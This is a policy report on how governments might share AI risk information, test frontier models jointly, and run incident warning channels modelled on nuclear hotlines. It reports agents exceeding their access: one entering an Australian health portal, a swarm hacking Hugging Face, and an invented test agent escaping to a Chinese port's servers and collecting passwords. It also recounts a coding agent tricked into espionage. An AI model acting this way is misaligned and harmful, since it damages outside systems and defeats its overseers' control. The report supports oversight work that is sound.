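# Information sharing and joint testing of advanced AI as early agreements between governments

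## Why governments would share AI risk information and test models together

Governments could make two limited agreements about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under an information-sharing agreement, they would tell each other about serious incidents and about dangers they have found in these systems. Under a joint-testing agreement, they would test the systems by common methods or run tests together. Unlike the arms-control treaties that some researchers propose for AI, neither agreement would limit what a country may build.

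Heads of government have begun to press for cooperation on AI. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

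### Models, tests and the bodies that run them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines the term more narrowly as the largest models yet by computing power used in training, where they may also threaten national security. In 2024 the emerging threshold for extra official scrutiny was 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. Governments count operations because they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, or even released it.

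Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download theirs.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or of how it tends to behave. The result depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. In red teaming, testers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave.

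Scale AI, a company, worked with the US government to build DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions announced in October 2026. The answers could be used for good or harm, since the process for making a useful material may also make a dangerous one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the test is meant to measure uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous, a result that reflects their behaviour rather than their skill. Accuracy on written questions is only a stand-in for uplift, since it does not show whether a beginner could carry out the answers in a laboratory. Scale withholds the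 questions because models tend to learn any test that circulates widely and then score too well on it.

Companies know the most about frontier AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of American and Chinese institutions, places the expertise in building and testing them with small teams inside the leading laboratories. AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, know the next most. Ministries and security agencies usually know the least, though they hold most of the power to act. Asia Society calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both Washington and Beijing.

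The main American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though much writing about it still uses CAISI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see the full extent of a dangerous ability.

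These arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its mandate, under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers assessing the AI of "adversary" countries and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Those duties would be awkward if CAISI one day worked with Chinese testers.

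Other American knowledge about AI risks is secret. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories in a Top Secret setting to assess Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers, Asia Society notes. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not make it public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

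Britain set up the first state-backed institute of this kind in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and its purpose is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued against leaving all testing to companies, because evaluations that touch national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and count similar organisations in 10 other countries. But they point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that in September 2026 the two companies were preparing to withhold new models from it. UK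 AISI does not set rules either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers expertise and says the institute does not want to mandate requirements.

Several of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it.

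China has no direct equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025, links existing institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. It tests no models itself, though several of its members do, according to Asia Society. Other bodies hold legal authority, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which clears generative AI services for public use and requires security assessments from developers. American officials looking for a counterpart to CAISI would therefore have to deal with at least two groups, one that can test models and one that can make decisions about them.

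### Reasons to cooperate

An AI system can do harm in a country whose government has no authority over the company that built it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on computers by itself, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said its models had been trying to look up answers. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI did not notify Australia until 10 September, according to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). Australia's own systems had not detected the breach. An agreement between the two governments would not have made OpenAI report sooner, so it would have helped only if American officials had known of the breach earlier and had an established way to tell Australia.

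Even rival governments share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from criminals and terrorists. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites American and Chinese agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency as a recent case of rivals acting against a danger that neither could manage alone. Open-weight models make the problem harder, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The AI Security Institute tested two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. A hacking ability that only a few companies control today may therefore be available to anyone in any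 country in about half a year.

A government might also mistake a malfunction for an attack. An intrusion by a runaway agent can look much like one ordered by a foreign intelligence service, and officials may have to respond before they know which it was. Australia and the United States are allies, and Australia took its complaint to OpenAI's chief executive. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American military network, or an American company's agent broke into a Chinese one, officials would have more reason to suspect intent. A prompt call to say that the intrusion was an accident would be a confidence-building measure, which is a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting what the rival may build. The caller could be lying, so the call is more useful if the other side can check some of what it hears.

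Ignorance of a rival's safeguards does harm even without an accident. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and guardrails will assume that it has given up on safety to win the race. That belief weakens the case for caution at home. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, does not expect either side to take the other's word, but claims that officials who discuss a risk in detail can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it, which is useful evidence but no guarantee of what they will do. This seems right, but if the talks revealed that the other side hardly tests its models, they would confirm the fear they were meant to reduce.

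Allies and rivals alike also have a technical reason to cooperate, because nobody yet knows how to keep these systems safe as they grow more powerful. The Straits Times reported that UK AISI has described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more capable systems. Small institutes that test models costing billions of dollars to train can save effort by learning from each other's methods.

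Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a partner plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They consider tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers especially likely to expose sensitive information. Asia Society suggests that these same dangers may offer the most workable early agenda for the United States and China, because neither wants such abilities to spread to third parties. Both can be right, because the governments' shared interest is strongest in the area where each has the most sensitive information to protect.

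### Possible steps, in order of demand

Governments could take at least six steps, which the table sets out from the least to the most demanding.

| Step | What governments do | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials explain how they see the risks and what safeguards they have | Time and some candour |
| Incident warnings | One government alerts another to a serious AI incident over an agreed line, called an incident channel | Quick admission of a failure at home |
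| Exchange of test methods | Experts show each other how they test for a danger | Know-how that might also help to build the dangerous ability |
| Joint tests | Two or more governments plan an evaluation together and run it on the same model | Access to the model and agreement on method |
| Mutual recognition | One country's regulator accepts tests or inspections by another's | Reliance on foreign judgement |
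| Agreed limits with verification | Governments restrict what anyone may build and check that others comply | Intrusive inspection and less freedom of action |

The order is only a rough guide. Warning others about an accident in a secret military project could harm a government far more than exchanging test methods, some of which are already public. On 24 November 2026, for instance, CAISI invited public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

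Information sharing includes incident warnings and the exchange of test methods, and joint testing is the next step. Dialogue usually comes before both. It may be official, like the one the United States and China agreed to open in 2026, or Track II, in which experts from two countries talk unofficially and cannot commit their governments. Mutual recognition, which regulators of aircraft and medicines already practise, would be a later extension of joint testing.

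Agreed limits on AI would go well beyond sharing information or testing models together. Belfield describes one possible version, in which an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would monitor each country's AI rules and eventually inspect data centres. States without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would grow out of the institutes' first evaluations and the Network over years or decades. Sheehan expects less, and treats binding agreements between the United States and China as a bonus. Both still favour similar first steps, so a government can start exchanging test methods without first settling how far cooperation will go.

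### Parallel or joint, binding or not

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments acknowledge a shared view or independently pursue a common goal, from collaboration, in which they work together, though they note that scholars do not agree on the terms. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 is an example of coordination. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent to put AI to good use but set up no joint effort to do so. The American and British institutes collaborated when they ran a joint safety research and testing exercise. Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is mostly coordination, with some information passing between the two countries.

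Agreements also differ in whether they are legally binding. A memorandum of understanding normally records intentions without creating legal duties, and the United States and Britain chose this form in April 2024 when they agreed to develop AI tests together. A treaty creates obligations under international law. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country has the right to inspect the aircraft before the flight or to supply its own. The United States still left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

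For joint AI testing, the weaker form of agreement may also be more honest. UK AISI and CAISI have access to the leading models only because companies allow it, and a government cannot safely promise another state access it has no power to compel.

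## What governments could tell each other and what they would keep back

Two governments reveal little by telling each other that they test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. If they also share the test questions, prompts and correct answers, they share part of what a weapon maker would need. Most decisions about sharing are therefore about how much detail to include.

### Four dangers

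One of the four dangers that Bucknall and colleagues see in joint safety research is that it may make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it better behaved and also more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds the example of research into models' inner workings. Researchers do this work mainly to find out whether a model is safe, but in a few cases it has led to more efficient designs.

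A rival may also gain more than the country that shares. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets by themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. Cooperation may expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, analysts need to know a country's digital infrastructure well to estimate what an AI-run cyberattack could do to it, and their foreign partners would need the same knowledge. Lastly, a hostile partner may misuse shared computers or hide a weakness, known as a backdoor, in shared software.

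RAND also worries that safer systems invite riskier uses. An army might deploy a model that joint work had made somewhat more reliable, and the model's remaining faults might then set off a crisis.

### Eight kinds of information

| Information | What the receiver gains | What a rival could do with it | A safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk definitions and thresholds | Common terms, and a sense of what alarms the other side | Push for definitions that suit its own companies | General outcomes, without detailed attack scenarios |
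| Safety frameworks | Knowledge of what developers have promised | Very little | The published text |
| Test methods | Better tests at lower cost | Train a model on the test | The design of the test, without its tasks |
| Test results | A warning about models it has not tested | Pick out a dangerous model with weak safeguards | Overall scores |
| Observed misuse | Signs to look for at home | Learn how investigators caught the culprits | A delayed account that leaves out methods of detection |
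| Safeguard failures | A chance to check its own models for the same flaw | Exploit the flaw | A report after the developer has fixed it |
| Elicitation techniques | Results that it can interpret and repeat | Get more out of its own models | Hours spent and general principles |
| Domain knowledge in biology or cyber operations | Realistic tests | Build a weapon or plan an attack | Harmless stand-ins, or conclusions only |

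RAND prefers talks about definitions and frameworks because they reveal few technical details. Officials could discuss red lines, for instance, the levels of ability or dangerous behaviour at which a model deserves special concern. But more precise definitions are more sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biology test into what companies should publish, what they should show only to trusted experts and agencies, and what they should keep to those directly responsible for the model's safety. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, would publish the general research question. It would show only trusted experts a full threat model, which describes who might cause harm and by what steps. For the gravest threats, it would withhold most of the threat model even from them.

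A safety framework is a developer's account of which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Many developers publish theirs, and Bucknall and colleagues cite voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies have signed. A foreign government still needs to know whether the companies keep their promises. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year.

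Test methods are riskier to share because a developer can train on them. If a test consists of hacking tasks with automatic scoring, the developer can have a model attempt them thousands of times and reward the successful attempts. Sheehan would accept some of this risk. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Where technical exchanges looked too dangerous, he would have officials discuss broader approaches to testing instead. The principle is sensible, but there is no common scale for safety and capability, so officials would have to guess at both numbers.

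Test results look easier to summarise. The Forum would publish a model's overall accuracy and level of risk, while taking care not to draw attention to especially vulnerable models. Some experts want more openness when a test finds no dangerous ability, since there is less to leak and outsiders need to check a reassuring claim. But scores can mislead when they are published without the test conditions. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the testers had switched off the safeguards of the American models they compared it with. Someone who saw only the scores would not know that ordinary users get more restricted versions of those American models.

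Rival governments can more easily exchange reports of AI misuse when the culprits are criminals whom neither government supports. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators tricked the model into treating the job as defensive security testing, and that it did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic published an account in November, which other governments could use to look for similar attacks. But the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and telling Beijing exactly how it had noticed the intrusion might have helped the attackers avoid detection the next time.

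The usual way to protect information about safeguard failures is to delay its wider release. The Forum would restrict the details of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) to people who must act on them. The restriction would end once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed. Delay works for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but it does little for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), almost all Chinese models are open source, so delay would give the least protection to findings about the models that American testers would most want to discuss with Chinese testers.

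Sharing elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to get a model's best performance, can help a rival improve its products. Researchers found some years ago that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now receive this instruction automatically. But a foreign institute that doesn't know the technique cannot repeat the test or tell whether a low score is due to the model or to poor testing. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish their techniques, but too many others disagreed, so the Forum suggests a compromise. Companies would publish the hours that testers spent or general principles, such as letting the model use tools, and the rest would stay among trusted experts.

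Domain knowledge is the specialist biology or hacking skill that testers need to write realistic questions and judge the answers. Testers can remove the dangerous part. For example, the Forum recommends publishing one sample question from a biology test without details such as the name of the virus. Testers can also replace a dangerous experiment with a harmless one, but a foreign government then has to trust their judgement that the substitute is realistic.

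### Proposed limits for the United States and China

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April, Knight and Singer (2026) argue that the two governments should discuss how they look for risks but keep back the specifics of what they find. They suggest comparing how each country organises red teams and uses other AI models in place of human testers. They also suggest discussing laboratory studies that measure whether a model helps people to make dangerous compounds, including what security such a laboratory needs.

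Knight and Singer would keep four things off the table:

- the exact methods testers use to make models misbehave
- ways of getting models to reveal sensitive data
- the precise biological or chemical knowledge that would make a model dangerous
- any safeguard that a partner could understand only with access to the model's inner workings

Governments could still discuss filters and usage restrictions that work from outside the model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by Carnegie in May, repeated the main limits and added that American officials should work with the leading developers to prepare for the talks. The companies know which details would reveal trade secrets, though Singer warns officials that companies have interests of their own.

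An American official would probably most like to hear from a Chinese counterpart that a particular model, about to become available for download, can help an amateur make a pathogen. But that is a finding, so under a strict reading of the rule China would not share it. The two governments would need a separate agreement on urgent warnings to cover such a case.

Other writers would set different limits. RAND's January 2025 commentary suggests that the United States might do best to avoid technical cooperation and talk about subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. MacCarthy and Schonander would let each side share much more, including its tools for testing models, making them follow their users' intentions and confining them to safe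 environments, but would limit the subjects discussed. Their initial list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. They exclude American controls on chip exports, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-source development.

Much of this disagreement depends on how large the American lead is and how much it matters. When RAND published its commentary, it judged that the United States "quite clearly" led in technical safety. Chinese open-weight models have since come within months of the frontier on cyber tasks, so the United States has less to give away in that field. But RAND also argued that a lead of a few months becomes more valuable if AI progress speeds up. The case for sharing test designs is therefore stronger than it was in early 2025, but elicitation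 techniques are still a poor place to start because a rival can use them immediately.

### Which joint projects are easiest

Bucknall and colleagues also compare four areas in which rivals might do technical work together: verification, protocols, evaluations and infrastructure. Verification is research into ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. They judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise governments to avoid the harder two.

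One argument for verification is that it can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. For instance, an inspector might check whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of data, which reveals less than an open-ended search for whatever data the developer used. Protocols carry little risk when they record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses, and a computer cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Joint evaluations may require elicitation techniques, secret knowledge or privileged access to the models.

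The ranking is fairly sound for research but less so for putting that research to use. Two countries can study inspection methods without opening a data centre. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that once inspectors go inside one, they may learn about the chips, the chips' weaknesses and the building's security systems. A backdoor in a verification tool would also be unusually harmful, because a government could use it to break an agreement while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

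The differences within each area may matter more than those between areas. Some evaluations expose little, such as tests of whether a model produces false or biased statements. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that such software exposes sensitive national systems. The Network has already used it alongside a Singaporean platform in a pilot exercise. A detailed protocol for a national security test could reveal far more than either those evaluations or the software. Governments also use standards to favour their own industries, so agreement on protocols may come slowly even where secrecy is not the problem.

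Low risk alone does not make a project worth doing, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of each area to later research. Protocols are safe to share partly because both sides already know most of what they contain, so sharing them may bring little benefit. Verification tools are most valuable when there is an agreement to verify, and the more modest proposals for the United States and China do not include one. A government choosing a first project might reasonably prefer a low-risk evaluation, such as one for false statements, to research on inspections that nobody has yet agreed to allow.

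### What companies already share

Competing companies have begun to exchange some of the most sensitive kinds of information. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they may use a jailbreak to improve their own safeguards or tests.

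Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that the exchange has made members' models safer, but outsiders have no other evidence of this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the exchange worked. He also argues that companies may avoid useful cooperation because they fear antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections before the members signed it.

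The agreement shows that competitors will share jailbreaks if they can agree on a narrow purpose. Governments would struggle to copy its limits on use. A company that broke those limits would risk its place in the group and perhaps a lawsuit, but no court could stop an intelligence service from exploiting a jailbreak that a foreign government had supplied for defence. Governments are not yet part of the arrangement. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them.

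### From a company to a foreign government

Suppose an American company discovers a prompt that bypasses its new model's biology safeguards. UK AISI would benefit from knowing, since other models may have the same weakness. The finding could be held back at several points before it reached UK AISI.

The company must first decide to tell its own government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks for its promises on this point because the wording is vague. That developer "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It might then share evaluation results and its plans for reducing the danger, subject to confidentiality. A jailbreak that engineers could fix in a day might never meet the condition for informing the authorities. The Forum also warns that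 companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage.

If the company does tell CAISI, officials may ask government biologists how dangerous the model's answers are. If the biologists draw on classified knowledge, their assessment may also be classified, and CAISI could not simply send it to London. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data and standards behind their intelligence and security uses of AI. CAISI could write a version without the classified information, but it would probably also want the company's consent to share it, because it depends on the company's goodwill for access to future models.

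British testers would then want to confirm the flaw on the model itself, but American export law can prevent that. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House adds that such restrictions also shut out foreign AI institutes, which weakens the evidence governments would need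 in a shared crisis.

The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 less than three weeks later. The order concerned the models and access to them, so CAISI might still have been able to describe a flaw in writing, but British testers would have had to accept the description without checking it.

A company can also keep a model from another government's testers without being ordered to. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI for testing, although it gave similar American organisations access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 only after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

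A government can also fail to share information with a company. Anthropic complained that officials gave no specific details of their security concern in the June order. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). If so, Anthropic was best placed to fix the flaw but had to infer from a letter what it might be.

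A Chinese institute would receive less information than a British one. Under the Forum's guidelines, trusted experts may learn that someone has found an exploitable flaw without learning which model has it or how the method works. An American official could perhaps send Beijing a similar message, advising Chinese testers to check how their own models respond to a general type of biology request. The testers would then have to find the flaw themselves.

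## Warning another government of a serious AI incident

An incident channel has to work at short notice, so two governments need to agree on most of its details in advance. The United States proposed one to China in September 2026 without explaining how it would work, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers a fuller design. It defines an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property, and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. The cause may be a malfunction, misuse, tampering or unexpected behaviour. A model that slowly gets worse at its job does not count. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and leave hostile acts by states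 to other mechanisms. That limit would be hard to keep in the first hours of an attack, when the government whose networks are affected most wants to know whether anyone ordered it.

### From detection to closure

A warning would go through seven steps:

1. Someone notices the incident. It could be the developer, the owner of a damaged network or a government agency.
2. An official decides that the incident meets the agreed threshold.
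3. That official's government contacts a named office in the other country.
4. It sends a short written message in an agreed format.
5. The receiving office confirms that the message is genuine and that it has understood it.
6. The two sides exchange questions and updates.
7. They agree that the emergency is over, and later review what happened.

A warning is most likely to stall while officials decide whether the incident is serious enough. If the threshold is actual harm, they will wait for proof of harm. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) avoids this by also covering accidents in which a release of radioactive material is only likely. An AI threshold could similarly cover, for example, any AI system that is running outside its developer's control and has reached foreign computers or probably will.

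Choosing which office to name is also hard. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from CAISI, for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration for China. They prefer civilian bodies because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political quarrel. But Asia Society finds that no institution in Washington is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for talks with rivals about reducing risk, and it lists eight interested Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies. The warning would arrive late if the duty officer had to consult them all.

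Confirming a message has two parts, neither of which establishes that its contents are true. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps them separate in its emergency system. As the IAEA (2011) explains in a report on the Fukushima disaster, authentication establishes that a message came from an official contact point, and verification establishes that it is clear, consistent and understood.

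It may be harder to establish that an AI incident is over than that a nuclear one is. Engineers can measure whether a reactor is still releasing radiation, but a runaway agent may have left programs on computers that nobody has thought to check. Godek and Elmgren therefore propose, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, that the United States and China consult after an incident and review it together.

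### An invented case

An American company is testing how well a new agent can hack by having it look for a hidden file on a closed network. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, Washington time, the agent discovers a badly configured connection to the internet and starts looking for the file elsewhere. It enters the servers of a Chinese port operator and installs a small program to collect passwords.

The company's engineers notice the unusual traffic at midnight and stop the agent forty minutes later. They can see from its logs where it went. At 1:30 a.m. the company calls CAISI, whose experts believe the logs but cannot tell whether the agent changed anything in the systems that run the port's cranes. No one has reported any harm. If the agreement covered only actual harm, the experts would keep investigating, but it also covers likely harm, so they recommend a warning. The State Department's duty officer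 sends it at 2:30 a.m., which is mid-afternoon on Saturday in Beijing.

| What the first message needs | What it contains in this case |
|---|---|
| Nature and time of the incident | An AI agent left a test network at about 9 p.m. on Friday and entered outside computers |
| Intent | It was an accident, and no government ordered it |
| Foreign systems affected | The network addresses of the port operator's servers |
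| Whether the danger continues | The company has stopped the agent, but a program that it installed may still be running |
| What the receiver can do | Disconnect those servers, preserve their logs and change the passwords |
| What the sender does not know | Whether the agent altered the crane controls |
| Next contact | The duty officer's details, and an update within two hours |

The message can leave out the names of the company and the model, the model's other abilities, its weights, the design of the test and the full explanation of how the agent escaped. The government can also report the cause later. The 1986 convention requires a government to share only the information it has at the time, followed by updates at suitable intervals.

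The Chinese office acknowledges the message within minutes and repeats the addresses back. It does not have to accept the American account. Engineers at the port compare the addresses and times with their own logs and find the program, so they can confirm much of the message themselves. They cannot confirm that the escape was an accident, because an intelligence service caught spying on the port might send the same warning.

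China then asks whether the agent copied any data and requests its full logs. The United States shares the logs of what the agent did on the port's servers but withholds the part that shows how the company tests its models. The two sides close the incident four days later, after the port has checked its crane controls and both countries have searched for other copies of the agent.

According to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants China to know that whatever the drone does is unintended. In the other, China learns that a model built in a third country is gathering money on stock markets and trying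 to get into critical infrastructure. A channel limited to warnings about a government's own companies would not cover the second case.

### Three nuclear precedents

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | A "time of emergency", left undefined | None for sending a message, but prompt delivery to the head of government | Whatever the leaders choose to write | Many crises, including the wars of 1967 and 1973 in the Middle East |
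| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war | Immediately | No fixed list | Unclear, because most crisis messages are secret |
| Convention on Early Notification, 1986 | An accident whose radioactive release could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith", with details to follow promptly | Time, place and nature, then cause, release, weather, measurements and protective steps | Japan reported on Fukushima under a voluntary clause |

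The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in response to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) is very short, and its annex covers teleprinters, spare parts and coding tapes in far more detail than the main text covers emergencies. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two countries used the hotline dozens of times. It let leaders talk when they wanted to but did not oblige them to report anything.

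The 1971 agreement added that obligation and also required the country that owned the weapon to try to make it harmless or destroy it. An AI agreement could copy both duties, so that a government would have to report a runaway agent and make its developer shut it down. Ruhl would go further and have governments announce major training runs and new military AI systems, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some planned missile launches. These disclosures would cover ordinary activity rather than accidents and would show a rival how fast the other side was moving, so governments would probably resist them much more strongly.

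The 1986 convention followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April that year. The Soviet government did not announce the accident publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention five months later, and it now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Each party must name a contact point that is available at all times. But the convention sets no deadline in hours, and the country where the accident happened must judge first whether foreigners may be affected.

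After the Fukushima accident on 11 March 2011, the contact points worked well from the start, but the IAEA had to press Japan for details. The agency's own earthquake specialists raised the alarm, and its emergency centre reached the official Japanese contact point 95 minutes after the earthquake. Other governments could read a first message on a secure website 45 minutes later. But Japan provided its information under the convention's voluntary clause, which covers accidents outside the mandatory definition. The head of the IAEA flew to Tokyo the following week to press for timely official information, and the agency sent liaison officers to improve communication with the Japanese regulator.

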